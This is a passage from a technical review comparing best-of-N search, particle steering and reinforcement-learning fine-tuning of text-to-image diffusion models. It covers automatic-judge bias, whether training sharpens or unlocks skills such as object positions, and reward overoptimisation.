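Across all prompts, the person's picks from sets of eight images and the fine-tuned model's images were each correct 79.1% of the time. This agrees with the exchange rate of 7.5, but that overall figure combines a rate of about three for most prompts with a rate far above eight for prompts about positions.

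Training helps with positions because the layout forms early in denoising. On 33 prompts where training had helped a lot, Bhatnagar switched between the fine-tuned and base models partway through each image. When the fine-tuned model ran the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model ran the rest, 89% of the gain remained, compared with only 30% in the opposite order. A base model that starts with the wrong arrangement rarely corrects it later, so each new attempt at a position prompt is likely to fail in the same way.

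### How the judge changes the verdict

Both automatic judges got the size of the gap wrong, in opposite directions. If people find a share $a$ of the images correct, and a judge passes a share $s$ of the correct images and $f$ of the wrong ones, the judge reports an accuracy of

$$a\,s + (1-a)\,f$$

$s$ and $f$ differed between the two sets of images. If they had been the same, the judge would still have ranked the two options correctly, though it would usually have shrunk the gap. The table uses the 796 images of the first check, with best-of-16 before the slash and the fine-tuned model after it.

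| Judge | Correct images passed (%) | Wrong images passed (%) | Reported accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 70.4 / 75.9 | −5.5 |
| Detector judge | 78.9 / 89.7 | 13.6 / 9.4 | 59.5 / 70.4 | −10.8 |
| Vision-language judge | 95.0 / 95.0 | 34.7 / 18.8 | 77.1 / 76.6 | +0.5 |
| Both must pass | 77.9 / 87.4 | 11.0 / 7.3 | 58.0 / 68.1 | −10.1 |

The detector judge rejected about a fifth of the correct best-of-16 images but only a tenth of the correct fine-tuned ones, which doubled the apparent gap. Most of the imbalance came from colours. The detector judge uses the same colour classifier as the GenEval reward, and the fine-tuned model was trained on that reward. The shared classifier explains only part of the imbalance, which shrank but remained when Bhatnagar substituted a classifier trained elsewhere. The official GenEval code showed a similar bias on the prompts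 with familiar objects, giving gaps of 10 to 11 points, compared with 6 to 7 when people judged the images. GenEval scores are therefore likely to exaggerate the advantage of a model trained on GenEval over best-of-N.

The vision-language judge recognised correct images equally well from both models but accepted too many of the wrong images that best-of-16 selected. By the formula, accepting wrong images added about 10 points to the reported accuracy of best-of-16 and 5 points to that of the fine-tuned model, which cancelled the real gap. Selection causes the mistakes on best-of-16 images. A wrong image can win only if a vision-language picker ranks it above fifteen others, so the wrong winners tend to contain errors that such models fail to detect. One of them, for example, showed a mouse lying in a bowl instead of next to it.

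A larger judge and one from another developer had the same problem. Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters passed 33% of the incorrect images selected by search and 15% of the incorrect images from the fine-tuned model, while Idefics3 passed 32% and 18%. Averaged over both human checks, the detector judge overstated the fine-tuned model's lead by 4.5 points and the original vision-language judge understated it by 8.0. Bhatnagar recommends having people check the images a search selects, since a judge that is accurate on random images can still fail on those images.

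### Better pickers and other models

A stronger picker would help best-of-N on prompts where the base model already draws correct images. In the second check, people rated the images chosen by a 38-billion-parameter picker 2.3 points behind the fine-tuned model's, a difference that could be chance. Its improvement over the smaller picker may be partly luck, because the automatic judges rated it less than one point better when averaged over all possible sets of sixteen images. On the detector judge's scores, a picker that used separate questions about objects, counts, colours and positions was 6.4 points behind the fine-tuned model, compared with 9.6 for one that used a single yes-or-no question.

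A more sophisticated way of searching for candidates, a form of zeroth-order search with four rounds of four images, raised accuracy by only 1.8 points over best-of-16 with the same compute. That difference could be due to chance.

The main result also held when FLUX.1-dev, a larger base model, was compared with a version of it fine-tuned on the GenEval reward. One base image was correct for 46.0% of prompts, best-of-16 for 62.1%, and one fine-tuned image for 70.3%. With a perfect picker, the exchange rate was 6.4. Most of the gap again came from positions, but the evidence is weaker because no person checked the FLUX images. As with Stable Diffusion, scoring with the vision-language judge alone showed no gap.

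Not all the other fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium beat best-of-16. One image from the DiffusionNFT model was correct for 63.5% of prompts, 4.7 points more than best-of-16, with an exchange rate of 5.2. A second Flow-GRPO run, by another group, reached 69.6%. A run without the KL penalty reached only 58.1%, about level with best-of-16, so fine-tuning on GenEval doesn't guarantee a lead. That run kept most of its advantage on prompts about positions but lost accuracy on the others.

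Steering compares more favourably on text rendering because the reward is also good at picking correct images. Bhatnagar tested 200 prompts that asked for particular words in the image. A single image was correct for 32.8% of prompts with the base model and 57.5% with a Flow-GRPO model trained on text recognition. With the text-recognition reward picking among its images, the base model needed 5.6 images to match the fine-tuned model. With the general vision-language picker, 32 images weren't enough. Only a vision-language model judged correctness, and in a test on 60 images, about a fifth of those it passed were wrong.

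The prompts may favour fine-tuning. All 398 follow GenEval's sentence templates, which Flow-GRPO also used in training, and Bhatnagar cites work in which a GenEval-trained model lost accuracy when its prompts were reworded. The human checks all used the same prompts and stored images, and two people made nearly all the labels. The checks measured only whether an image matched its prompt. The best-of-16 and fine-tuned images scored about the same on an automatic measure of visual appeal.

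### When both models get several tries

Users can also run best-of-N on a fine-tuned model. With the same picker, best-of-16 raised the Flow-GRPO model from 68.0% to 77.8%, 19 points above best-of-16 with the base model. This is the relevant comparison for a service that already has the fine-tuned model and can generate sixteen images per prompt.

The fine-tuned model's lead shrinks as the number of images grows. With a perfect picker, it fell from 26.8 points at one image each to 11.8 points at 32 each. Two fine-tuned images matched 15.6 base images, about twice the ratio for one, and four did better than 32 base images.

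On harder prompts, the fine-tuned model's lead can disappear when both models generate many images. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) compared the same two models on GenEval2, a newer benchmark with more complex prompts. The GenEval2 score is an average with partial credit, not a percentage of correct images. One Flow-GRPO image scored 0.235 and one base image 0.180, but the best of four base images scored 0.337, so the base model needed fewer than four images to match one Flow-GRPO image. With 16 images each, the fine-tuned model was slightly ahead, 0.507 to 0.498. At 32 they were level, and at 128 the base model led 0.685 to 0.666.

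Wang and Ying picked images with the benchmark's own scorer, so their results show what a nearly ideal picker could achieve. The scorer relies on Qwen3-VL, the model that accepted a third of the wrong winners in Bhatnagar's check. Its errors probably inflate the best-of-4 score in the comparison with a single fine-tuned image. The errors matter less when both models get the same number of images, because both benefit from the search.

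The pattern also depended on the task. For text rendering, the fine-tuned models stayed ahead with any number of images up to 128, though the base model came close. For human preference, they kept most of their lead throughout. In that test, the models were trained on PickScore and the images were selected and scored with HPSv2, so the gain carried over to a scorer not used in training.

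## Does training reach images that search of the base model cannot find?

Reinforcement learning could improve a generator in two ways. It might only make the base model's rare successes more frequent, in which case a user could get the same images without training by generating enough samples and selecting well among them. Zhang and Liu call this sharpening. Or it might produce correct images for prompts where no practical search of the base model finds any, which they call unlocking.

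Whether training sharpens a skill or unlocks it depends on how many images are sampled, because a diffusion model gives almost every image some tiny probability. Zhang and Liu therefore define both terms for a fixed number of samples, usually 32 per prompt. They define $k^*$ as the smallest $k$ at which the base model's pass@k reaches the fine-tuned model's pass@1. This is the number of base images needed to match one fine-tuned image, assuming a perfect picker. If $k^*$ is at most 32, the skill is sharpened when training raises pass@32 by no more than 0.02 and mixed when it raises pass@32 by more. If $k^*$ is greater than 32, the skill is unlocked. For a single prompt, unlocking means that the base model fails in all 32 attempts and the fine-tuned model succeeds.

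### Results by skill

Zhang and Liu applied these definitions to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after Flow-GRPO. They used the 553 GenEval prompts, none of which was in the training set, and gave both models the same 32 seeds. The base model's number comes first in each pair.

| Skill | Correct images | pass@32 | $k^*$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% / 98% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 4 | sharpened |
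| Two objects | 50% / 95% | 0.99 / 0.99 | 10 | sharpened |
| Counting | 55% / 94% | 0.99 / 1.00 | 8 | sharpened |
| Colours | 71% / 89% | 0.96 / 0.97 | 5 | sharpened |
| Attribute binding | 37% / 79% | 0.90 / 0.98 | 8 | mixed |
| Position | 16% / 94% | 0.69 / 1.00 | over 32 | unlocked |
| All prompts | 51% / 91% | 0.92 / 0.99 | 31 | – |

The overall $k^*$ of 31 does not describe any individual skill. On the four sharpened skills, the base model already solves 347 of the 353 prompts within 32 attempts, so pass@32 could hardly rise. The rows for these skills show how many base-model samples match the gain from training, but they can't show whether training would have solved harder prompts of the same kind.

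For 31 of the 100 position prompts, the base model produced no correct image in 32 attempts. The fine-tuned model solved all 31, and 93% of its images for them were correct. Zhang and Liu then generated 128 images with the base model for every position prompt. At least one was correct for 20 of the 31, but pass@128 over all position prompts was 0.89, below the 0.94 that the fine-tuned model reached with one image.

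The base model mainly fails at arranging the objects. Asked for "a dog right of a tie", it usually draws a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of 32 images for this prompt, but never in the requested arrangement. Across all 31 prompts, with 128 attempts each, the base model drew both objects in 28% of its images and arranged them correctly in 5% of those. On the same prompts, the fine-tuned model arranged the objects correctly in 98% of the images where it drew both.

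Zhang and Liu rely most on comparing each prompt's success rate before and after training. If training only made existing successes more frequent, prompts that started with lower success rates should also end with lower ones. This did not happen for positions, though it did for the other five skills.

| Base successes in 32 attempts | Correct after training, position prompts | Correct after training, other prompts |
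|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 31% |
| 1–2 | 91% | 44% |
| 3–8 | 97% | 82% |
| 9–16 | 95% | 93% |

Positions account for 35% of the total gain in correct images. Choosing the best of eight base images with the same detector recovers 41% of the gain on positions and 90% of the gain on the other five skills together. The training reward also uses this detector, so these figures could favour the fine-tuned model. But the people in Bhatnagar's checks also saw a large lead for the fine-tuned model on positions.

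The evidence from text rendering is mixed. On 200 prompts, a Flow-GRPO model trained on text recognition rendered 64% of texts exactly right, compared with 19% for the base model, with a $k^*$ of 12. It also correctly rendered 37 of the 42 texts that the base model never got right in 32 attempts. Pass@32 rose by 0.11 for texts of up to 13 characters and by 0.26 for those of 17 or more, where the base model had more room to improve.

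### How a prompt with no successes can improve

The model can't learn how to arrange objects from a Flow-GRPO group in which no image arranges them correctly. If the model learned about each prompt only from that prompt's own groups, training could raise the prompt's success rate at most to the base model's pass@k, where $k$ is roughly the number of images generated for that prompt during training.

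However, the same weights serve every prompt. Suppose training takes a small step on prompt $c$, with learning rate $\eta$ and expected reward $J(c)$. For another prompt $c'$, the log-probability of a denoising path $\tau'$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau' \mid c')^{\top}\;\nabla_\theta J(c)$$

The change is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. If the base model fails on both prompts for the same reason, such as giving little weight to the words "left of", a correction learned from successes on $c$ should also make correct images more likely for $c'$. This can happen even if $c'$ has had no successes.

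On this account, training unlocks images only if many prompts share a weakness, the model sometimes succeeds on those prompts and can learn from the successes, and the training data contains enough of them. Position prompts meet all three conditions. The base model gets 16% of position images right, and position prompts make up 41% of those that Flow-GRPO samples during training.

Some failures are specific to one word. The base model draws "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear. Training on other prompts doesn't correct this, and the KL penalty discourages the model from changing how it draws bears. The regular Flow-GRPO model failed on this prompt all 32 times, while a version trained without the penalty succeeded all 32 times. But that version also got worse by more than 10 points on ten other prompts, compared with one for the regular model.

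Zhang and Liu didn't measure whether the gradients actually align. They tested the account through what it predicts about training.

### Training with held-out objects

In the main test, Zhang and Liu trained their own LoRA only on position prompts, using 60 of GenEval's 80 object classes. They then compared prompts that combined two practised classes with prompts that combined two of the 20 held-out classes. A prompt counts as "unsolved" if none of 32 images from the base model succeeded, which was true of 13 prompts with practised objects and 17 with held-out ones.

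| Training images | Correct, practised objects | Correct, held-out objects | Correct on unsolved prompts, practised | Correct on unsolved prompts, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 26,000 | 24% | 25% | 3% | 4% |
| 44,000 | 30% | 25% | 14% | 6% |
| 64,000 | 40% | 31% | 23% | 9% |
| 78,000 | 53% | 40% | 45% | 14% |
| 95,000 | 54% | 42% | 41% | 13% |

Training sharpened the model first. After 26,000 images, one image from the trained model was worth only two or three from the base model, and the unsolved prompts had barely improved. A rising reward early in training therefore doesn't show that the model is learning to solve new prompts. A shorter run on all skills, with 14,000 images, gave the same result, with one trained-model image worth about two base images on every skill, including for held-out objects.

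The model began to solve previously unsolved prompts later, and its progress depended on the objects. Unsolved prompts with held-out objects improved much more slowly than those with practised objects. This suggests that the model learns to place objects partly one class at a time, because simply learning what "left of" means should have helped both equally. The public Flow-GRPO model, which trained on all 80 classes with far more computation, gets 94% of images right on the first set of unsolved prompts and 78% on the second.

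Practice on the exact prompt made no measurable difference. Of the 59 test prompts with objects practised in training, 50 had appeared in training and nine had not, and both sets reached 53% after 78,000 images. Training used each prompt only about once, so it can't have found a good image for each one by repeated sampling and then memorised it. The improvement must have come mostly from other prompts, as the account predicts. This evidence comes from only one training run, and Zhang and Liu don't know why progress stalled between 78,000 and 95,000 images.

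### Changing the layout

Bhatnagar found further signs that training does more than reweight what the base model draws. If training had reached the tilted distribution for a reward of 0 or 1, it would have multiplied the odds of a correct image by the same factor on every prompt. The average factor was about six, but it varied widely, and sampling noise can't explain 69% of the variation. The factor was larger on prompts where the base model was weaker. If it had been six on every prompt, 61.5% of the fine-tuned model's images would have been correct, compared with the 68.0% that Bhatnagar observed. Simulations suggest that the estimation method accounts for only about 1.7 percentage points of this difference.

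Comparing images from the same seed shows that training doesn't mainly repair near misses. The fine-tuned model produced a correct image from 51.7% of the seeds where the base model had failed, and failed on 7.7% of the seeds where the base model had succeeded. Within a prompt, the fine-tuned model was no more likely to succeed on a seed whose failed base image scored close to correct than on one whose base image scored badly.

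In Bhatnagar's model-switching experiment, the first 8 of 40 steps accounted for 89% of the gain, which suggests that the gain comes from the layout. Half of the gain was present after 3.5 steps, when the picture is still about 97% noise. Classifier-free guidance acts later. When Bhatnagar switched it off after 8 steps, only 36% of its benefit remained.

A search can change an image's layout only by finding a different starting noise or intervening very early in sampling. On position prompts, best-of-16 reached 40% accuracy and Bhatnagar's zeroth-order search reached 48%, while a single image from the fine-tuned model reached 78%.

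### Prompts that only one model solves

Bhatnagar counted the prompts for which each model produced at least one correct image. Each model made 128 attempts at prompts that were hard for either model and 32 at the rest. Both models solved 362 of the 398 prompts, only the fine-tuned model solved 20, only the base model solved three, and neither solved the remaining 13. A person checked every prompt that the automatic judges had assigned to only one model, and looked through the other model's ten highest-ranked images for a success the judges had missed. A second round of labelling, with written rules for unclear colours and counts, raised the number of prompts solved only by the base model to five and left the fine-tuned model's number at 20.

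Bhatnagar then gave the base model 1,024 attempts at each of the 20 prompts, and it solved ten, including "three books and four bottles" and "a crown right of a sunflower". Eight of the ten unsolved prompts combine a position with unusual colours, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". The base model may have solved a few more, because the person checked only images that the judges had passed.

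For half of these prompts, training turned very rare successes into frequent ones. Generating and checking 1,024 images takes about half an hour on an A100 by Bhatnagar's timings, so few users would find those successes by search. It is unknown whether the base model could ever solve the other half.

The three prompts that only the base model solved include "four skateboards and two baseball bats". Training can also lose successes, though on these prompts it gained many more than it lost.

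### When the base model overtakes

Wang and Ying found larger losses. As described in the previous section, the base model overtook the Flow-GRPO model on GenEval2 when both generated many images and the benchmark's scorer picked the best. Wang and Ying explain this with quantiles. For one prompt, let $Q(u)$ be the reward that a share $u$ of a model's images don't exceed, so that $Q(0.5)$ is the median and $Q(0.99)$ is the cutoff for the top 1%.

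Drawing an image amounts to picking $u$ at random between 0 and 1, and the best of $N$ images is the one with the largest $u$. All $N$ values are below a given $u$ with probability $u^N$, so the largest has density $Nu^{N-1}$. If $\Delta Q(u)$ is the fine-tuned model's quantile minus the base model's, averaged over prompts, its advantage at $N$ images each is

$$A_N = \int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\; N u^{N-1}\, du$$

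When the best of $N$ images is kept, all quantiles count equally at $N = 1$, but the top 1% of a model's images receives 72% of the weight at $N = 128$. Training that improves typical images but worsens the best ones therefore helps at small $N$ and hurts at large $N$.

The measured quantiles on GenEval2 follow this pattern. Training raised most of them but lowered the highest, and as $N$ grew the base model overtook all four fine-tuned models that Wang and Ying tested: Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT, and the related methods GRPO-Guard and AWM. The effect depends on how many elements (objects, attributes, relations and numbers) a prompt contains. On prompts with three or four elements, training gave a large gain with one image, but most of that gain vanished at large $N$. On prompts with nine or ten, training changed single-image results little, and all four models were behind the base model at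 $N = 128$.

The reversal appeared again when one vision-language model picked the images and a model from another developer judged them, so it isn't specific to one scorer. Training for too long isn't the only cause either, because an earlier version of the Flow-GRPO model, with a GenEval score of 0.88, was already behind the base model at $N=4$. The reversal also occurred on ConceptMix, another benchmark of complex prompts, and with BAGEL, a model that handles both text and images.

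Wang and Ying traced the problem to the training objective by changing it. Their method, QUPO (Quantile Utility Policy Optimization), gives an image credit according to how much it raises the expected best reward in sets of $k$ images, and combines this credit for $k$ from 1 to 16. This makes rare successes count for much more than common ones. For $k=16$, if only one image in a group of 24 is correct, it gets a credit of 1. If six are correct, each gets less than 0.001, because a set of 16 would almost certainly contain another correct image.

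The table shows GenEval2 scores for models trained with the same number of updates. The second row uses QUPO with only $k=1$, which rewards the average image.

| Model | One image | Best of 16 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.180 | 0.498 | 0.685 |
| Trained with $k=1$ only | 0.207 | 0.501 | 0.673 |
| Trained with $k$ from 1 to 16 | 0.229 | 0.533 | 0.700 |

Including larger $k$ prevented the reversal, which is good evidence that rewarding only the average image contributes to it. A loss of variety alone doesn't explain the reversal, since the QUPO model's images are also less varied than the base model's. But the QUPO model's lead at 128 images is small, and on ConceptMix it is almost zero (0.856 against 0.854).

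### Reconciling the results

These findings are partly compatible, because training can unlock one skill while losing rare successes on others. Wang and Ying average over all skills, so losses elsewhere could hide a gain on positions. Their prompts also leave more room for losses, because the best images for prompts with nine or ten elements are rare for both models. GenEval prompts are short, and the base model solves most of them within 32 attempts, so it can't overtake a trained model that solves nearly all of them.

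Similarity to the training prompts probably matters too. Bhatnagar's study and Zhang and Liu's both used GenEval's sentence templates, on which Flow-GRPO trained. Even within those templates, the fine-tuned model's advantage is small for some combinations that training never included. On Bhatnagar's prompts for two kinds of object in given numbers, a perfect picker needs only 1.7 base images to match one fine-tuned image. On prompts that combine a colour with a position, which training didn't include either, 32 base images aren't enough. The results on held-out objects also show that unlocking weakens as prompts differ more from those used in training. Researchers still argue over sharpening in language models, where the starting point may matter as well. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to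 a pretraining checkpoint, but only sharpened a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning.

On Bhatnagar's 156 hardest prompts, with 128 images each and a perfect picker, the fine-tuned model was still 14.1 points ahead (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 23.1), but Wang and Ying found the base model ahead at the same number of images. The scoring may account for some of this disagreement. Bhatnagar's detector judge tends to inflate the fine-tuned model's lead. Wang and Ying's score gives partial credit, so the base model can lead without having more fully correct images. Neither study scored its images by the other's method, and Wang and Ying don't separate positions from other skills, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts rather than the scoring.

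## Which is more prone to overoptimising the reward?

Fine-tuning on a reward and optimising the starting noise by gradient are more prone to overoptimisation than best-of-N. They can push the generator towards images that the base model almost never makes, on which scorers are least reliable. Best-of-N only chooses among ordinary samples, so a faulty score can do less damage. Particle methods fall in between, and their exact position depends on how they treat early scores. Most of the experimental evidence fits this ranking, but none of the studies below compares steering with fine-tuning at the same KL divergence from the base model.

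### How a higher score can mean a worse image

Suppose an image's score is its true quality plus an error. The highest-scoring of many images then tends to have good quality and an error that raises its score. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, quality rises on average by half as much as the score, so these random errors only make the optimisation less efficient. Quality falls when the errors grow at the extremes, so that the very highest scores go to overrated images. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses the term "reward hacking" only for this case, in which scores rise while people find the images worse.

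The failures are often obvious. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) used the prompt "an image of a fly" and optimised the noise for an aesthetic score that doesn't depend on the prompt. The result scored highly but didn't show a fly. When they rewarded darkness instead, using a prompt for a white cat, the images turned almost completely black and the cat disappeared.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports subtler damage. Training on the preference scorer HPS produced garish, oversaturated pictures, and training on an object detector produced simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle. Under every reward tested, the model also drew warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged objects, such as a human body with a bear's head.

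To find out why the rewards didn't prevent this, they collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair has two images for the same prompt, one clean and one with visible artifacts. The table shows how often each scorer preferred the clean image. A tie counts as half, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
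| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Object detector (Grounding DINO) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

For two images of a bird above a pair of scissors, HPS scored the flawed image higher (0.299) than the clean one (0.280), while the detector gave both a perfect score. Training a generator on either reward would therefore not discourage the flaw.

### The limit on best-of-N

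Best-of-N can move only a limited distance from the base model, whatever the picker. Let $u$ again be the share of the base model's images for a prompt that score no higher than a given one. An ordinary sample has density 1, and the best of $N$, as derived earlier, has density $Nu^{N-1}$. If no two images tie, the KL divergence is therefore

$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\,\log\!\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du \;=\; \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

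*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is an upper bound in general. It gives 0.64 nats for $N = 4$, 1.84 for $N = 16$ and 6.6 for $N = 2{,}048$.

Ties in the reward make the true divergence smaller than the bound. In the earlier example, where best-of-4 raises the share of correct images from 30% to 76%, the divergence is only 0.45 nats. That reward has two values, so best-of-4 selects among correct images at random. With that reward, the divergence cannot exceed 1.20 nats for any $N$. Preference scorers such as PickScore almost never give two images the same score, so for them the bound is nearly exact.

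For large $N$, the formula is close to $\log N - 1$, so each further nat takes 2.7 times as many images. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 images per prompt, or some 30 hours on an A100 at the speeds Bhatnagar measured.

Best-of-N can't make any kind of image more than $N$ times as likely as it is under the base model. If the base model produces an all-black picture once in a million samples, best-of-16 with a darkness reward returns one at most 16 times in a million. The same limit applies to real improvements, such as layouts that the base model rarely draws. It also doesn't prevent mistakes on ordinary images. For instance, when a vision-language model picks a wrong image, a vision-language judge is unusually likely to accept it.

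### Methods without a fixed limit

With reinforcement learning, the developer decides how far the model can go. If training with the KL penalty leaves the model better than the base model on the penalised objective, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) \;\le\; \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{base}}}[r]\big)$$

For a reward between 0 and 1, the divergence is therefore at most $\lambda$ nats. A weak penalty (a large $\lambda$) permits a large change. Without a penalty, only the length and speed of training limit the change.

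Noise optimisation doesn't change the model's weights, but it can still drive the generator towards unusual images. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied DNO, which backpropagates the reward through the whole sampler and adjusts all the noise that goes into an image. The plain version sometimes produced high-scoring images outside the range of the base model. They traced this to noise that is very improbable under the usual Gaussian, and added a penalty for such noise.

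Zhai and colleagues found that this penalty isn't enough. The fly and the black pictures came from DNO with its penalty in place. They showed that two noise arrays can be very close and still produce very different images. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, which concerns whole distributions. A single optimised noise array can look ordinary and still lead to an image that the base model would almost never make.

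Zhai and colleagues therefore moved the penalty from the noise to the image. Their method, MIRA, compares the denoising path from the optimised noise with the path from the original noise, and uses the difference as a proxy for the KL divergence between the resulting images. In a human study, MIRA won 80.3% of head-to-head comparisons with methods such as DNO. It also reached lower rewards than DNO, so part of its advantage may come from optimising less.

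*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) points to another weakness of optimising pixels or latents. They contain so many values that an optimiser can often raise the reward through small changes that mean nothing to a viewer. The paper instead optimises the encoding of the empty prompt used in classifier-free guidance.

### Evidence from training

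Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image piece by piece, as a language model generates text. Because it isn't a diffusion model, the results apply to Stable Diffusion only by analogy. They ran about 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with each of four rewards: HPS, the detector, a vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt, and HPS plus the detector. Each run mainly raised scores similar to its own reward. The HPS run improved on aesthetic measures but got worse at including the right objects, while the detector run did the reverse. The HPS run's scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

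But artifacts didn't always make the model worse overall. On WISE, a benchmark that GPT-4o grades for consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty, all four runs improved the 1-billion-parameter model. HPS training raised its overall score from 0.28 to 0.36. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the same reward lowered the overall score from 0.469 to 0.451 and realism from 0.55 to 0.47. The other three runs matched or beat the 7-billion base model. A crude reward probably does more harm to a stronger base model.

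Flow models show the same pattern. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tracked both the reward and a "gold" score that stands for real quality during Flow-GRPO training. The gold score fell continuously as the reward rose. GRPO-Guard, which changes how training clips its updates, kept the gold score stable at a comparable reward. Since both models reached about the same reward, the difference in gold score must have come from how they were trained.

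*GARDO* (2025) tested the KL penalty with DiffusionNFT. Training on GenEval without the penalty lowered scores that weren't part of the reward, including the aesthetic score, PickScore and HPSv3. The penalty largely prevented this but made learning much slower. Bhatnagar also found that the penalty matters, since the Flow-GRPO model trained without it lost most of its lead over best-of-16.

A penalty can also fail to prevent overoptimisation. In Kim, Kim and Park (2025), *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, AlignProp's training runs usually ended in unrecognisable images, even with a KL penalty. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) names the "brittle" gradients of reward models as one cause of overoptimisation in fine-tuning. AlignProp follows those gradients directly, whereas DiffusionNFT uses only the reward scores.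 The two studies also used different rewards and penalty weights, so they don't isolate the effect of the gradients.

### Evidence from steering

Kim and colleagues made the most direct comparison of steering with fine-tuning on this question. Their method, DAS (diffusion alignment as sampling), combines particles with reward guidance and adds tempering, a gradual phasing-in of the reward like the rising $\lambda$ that improved FK steering. After $k$ denoising steps, it multiplies the reward by

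$$\tau_k = \min\{1,\; (1+\gamma)^k - 1\}$$

With $\gamma = 0.008$, the reward reaches full strength after about 90 of the 100 steps.

Kim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to compare DAS, with 16 particles, against DDPO, AlignProp with and without a KL penalty, and three guidance methods. The target was either the aesthetic score or PickScore. They also scored the images with HPSv2 and ImageReward, which none of the methods had optimised. Fine-tuning generally reached high target scores but did poorly on the held-out ones. Guidance maintained the held-out scores but barely raised the target. DAS did well on both, and when the target was PickScore it beat the fine-tuned models on every measure.

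The comparison has some weaknesses. DAS used 16 particles for each image, while a fine-tuned model generates one image with ordinary sampling. Kim and colleagues recommend searching for a good penalty weight when using DAS, but they ran the fine-tuning methods with close to their published settings. They did help AlignProp somewhat by using checkpoints from before it collapsed.

A second experiment comes closer to a fair test. Each method could query the true aesthetic scorer only 1,024 times. Each method trained a substitute scorer on the results and optimised images against that substitute. The fine-tuning method, SEIKO, backpropagates through the substitute with a KL penalty. UCB and bootstrap are two ways to account for the substitute's uncertainty.

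| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | HPSv2 (held out) | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (SEIKO), UCB | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 |
| Fine-tuning (SEIKO), bootstrap | 6.51 | 0.25 | −1.01 |
| DAS, UCB | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 |
| DAS, bootstrap | 6.73 | 0.28 | 1.27 |

In the UCB rows, tempered particle sampling and direct backpropagation reached nearly the same target score, but their ImageReward scores differed by more than 1.5 points. This is good evidence that tempered particle sampling overoptimises less. The comparison doesn't include Flow-GRPO or DiffusionNFT, which came later.

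Keeping the weights fixed did not by itself stop DAS from overoptimising the reward. When Kim and colleagues removed the tempering, the particles overoptimised the aesthetic score even with 32 of them, and ImageReward fell. With tempering, four or eight particles did well on both scores. The penalty in their target is also weak. They set $\lambda = 100$ for the aesthetic score, so an image that scores 0.1 points higher gets about 22,000 times the weight. The good results therefore seem to come more from careful sampling than from a target close to the base model.

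Overoptimisation is milder in searches that only select among finished images. Ma and colleagues call the problem "verifier hacking". They used different scoring methods to choose the best of 96 FLUX.1-dev images for each DrawBench prompt. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the chosen images from 0 to 100.

| Picker | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
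|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| All three combined | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting for beauty lowered the match with the prompt, and selecting for the match lowered beauty, but each loss was only 2% to 3%, and the Gemini grade rose with every picker. By contrast, Clark and colleagues found that long fine-tuning on either reward can make a model produce almost the same high-scoring image every time. Search did more harm on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether an image matches details of the prompt. The aesthetic picker lowered the benchmark's texture score from 0.63 to 0.58.

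More search may stop helping when the method for choosing among candidates is weak. In *Performance Plateaus in Inference-Time Scaling for Text-to-Image Diffusion Without External Models*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2025) selected starting noises without a separate scorer, using losses computed from the generator's own attention maps, which indicate where in the picture each word has an effect. GPT-4o then judged whether both requested subjects were present, recognisable and not blended together.

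On pairs of animals with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the CONFORM method raised the share of positive answers from 53% to 79% with 10 candidate noises and to 78% with 300. Most other combinations of method and model also gained little after the first 10 loss calculations. The search kept finding noises with a lower loss, but the loss was no longer a good indicator of image quality. The extra computation was wasted, though quality didn't collapse as it did in some training runs.

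### Which comparisons are like for like

A fair comparison would match the two methods on either reward or KL divergence and measure which images people prefer. Few of these studies do so.

| Study | Methods compared | Equal reward? | Equal KL divergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, main test | fine-tuning, guidance, particles | no | no |
| Kim and colleagues, limited queries | fine-tuning, particles | nearly, with UCB | no |
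| Wang and colleagues (GRPO-Guard) | two training methods | roughly | no |
| *GARDO* | training with and without a penalty | no | no |
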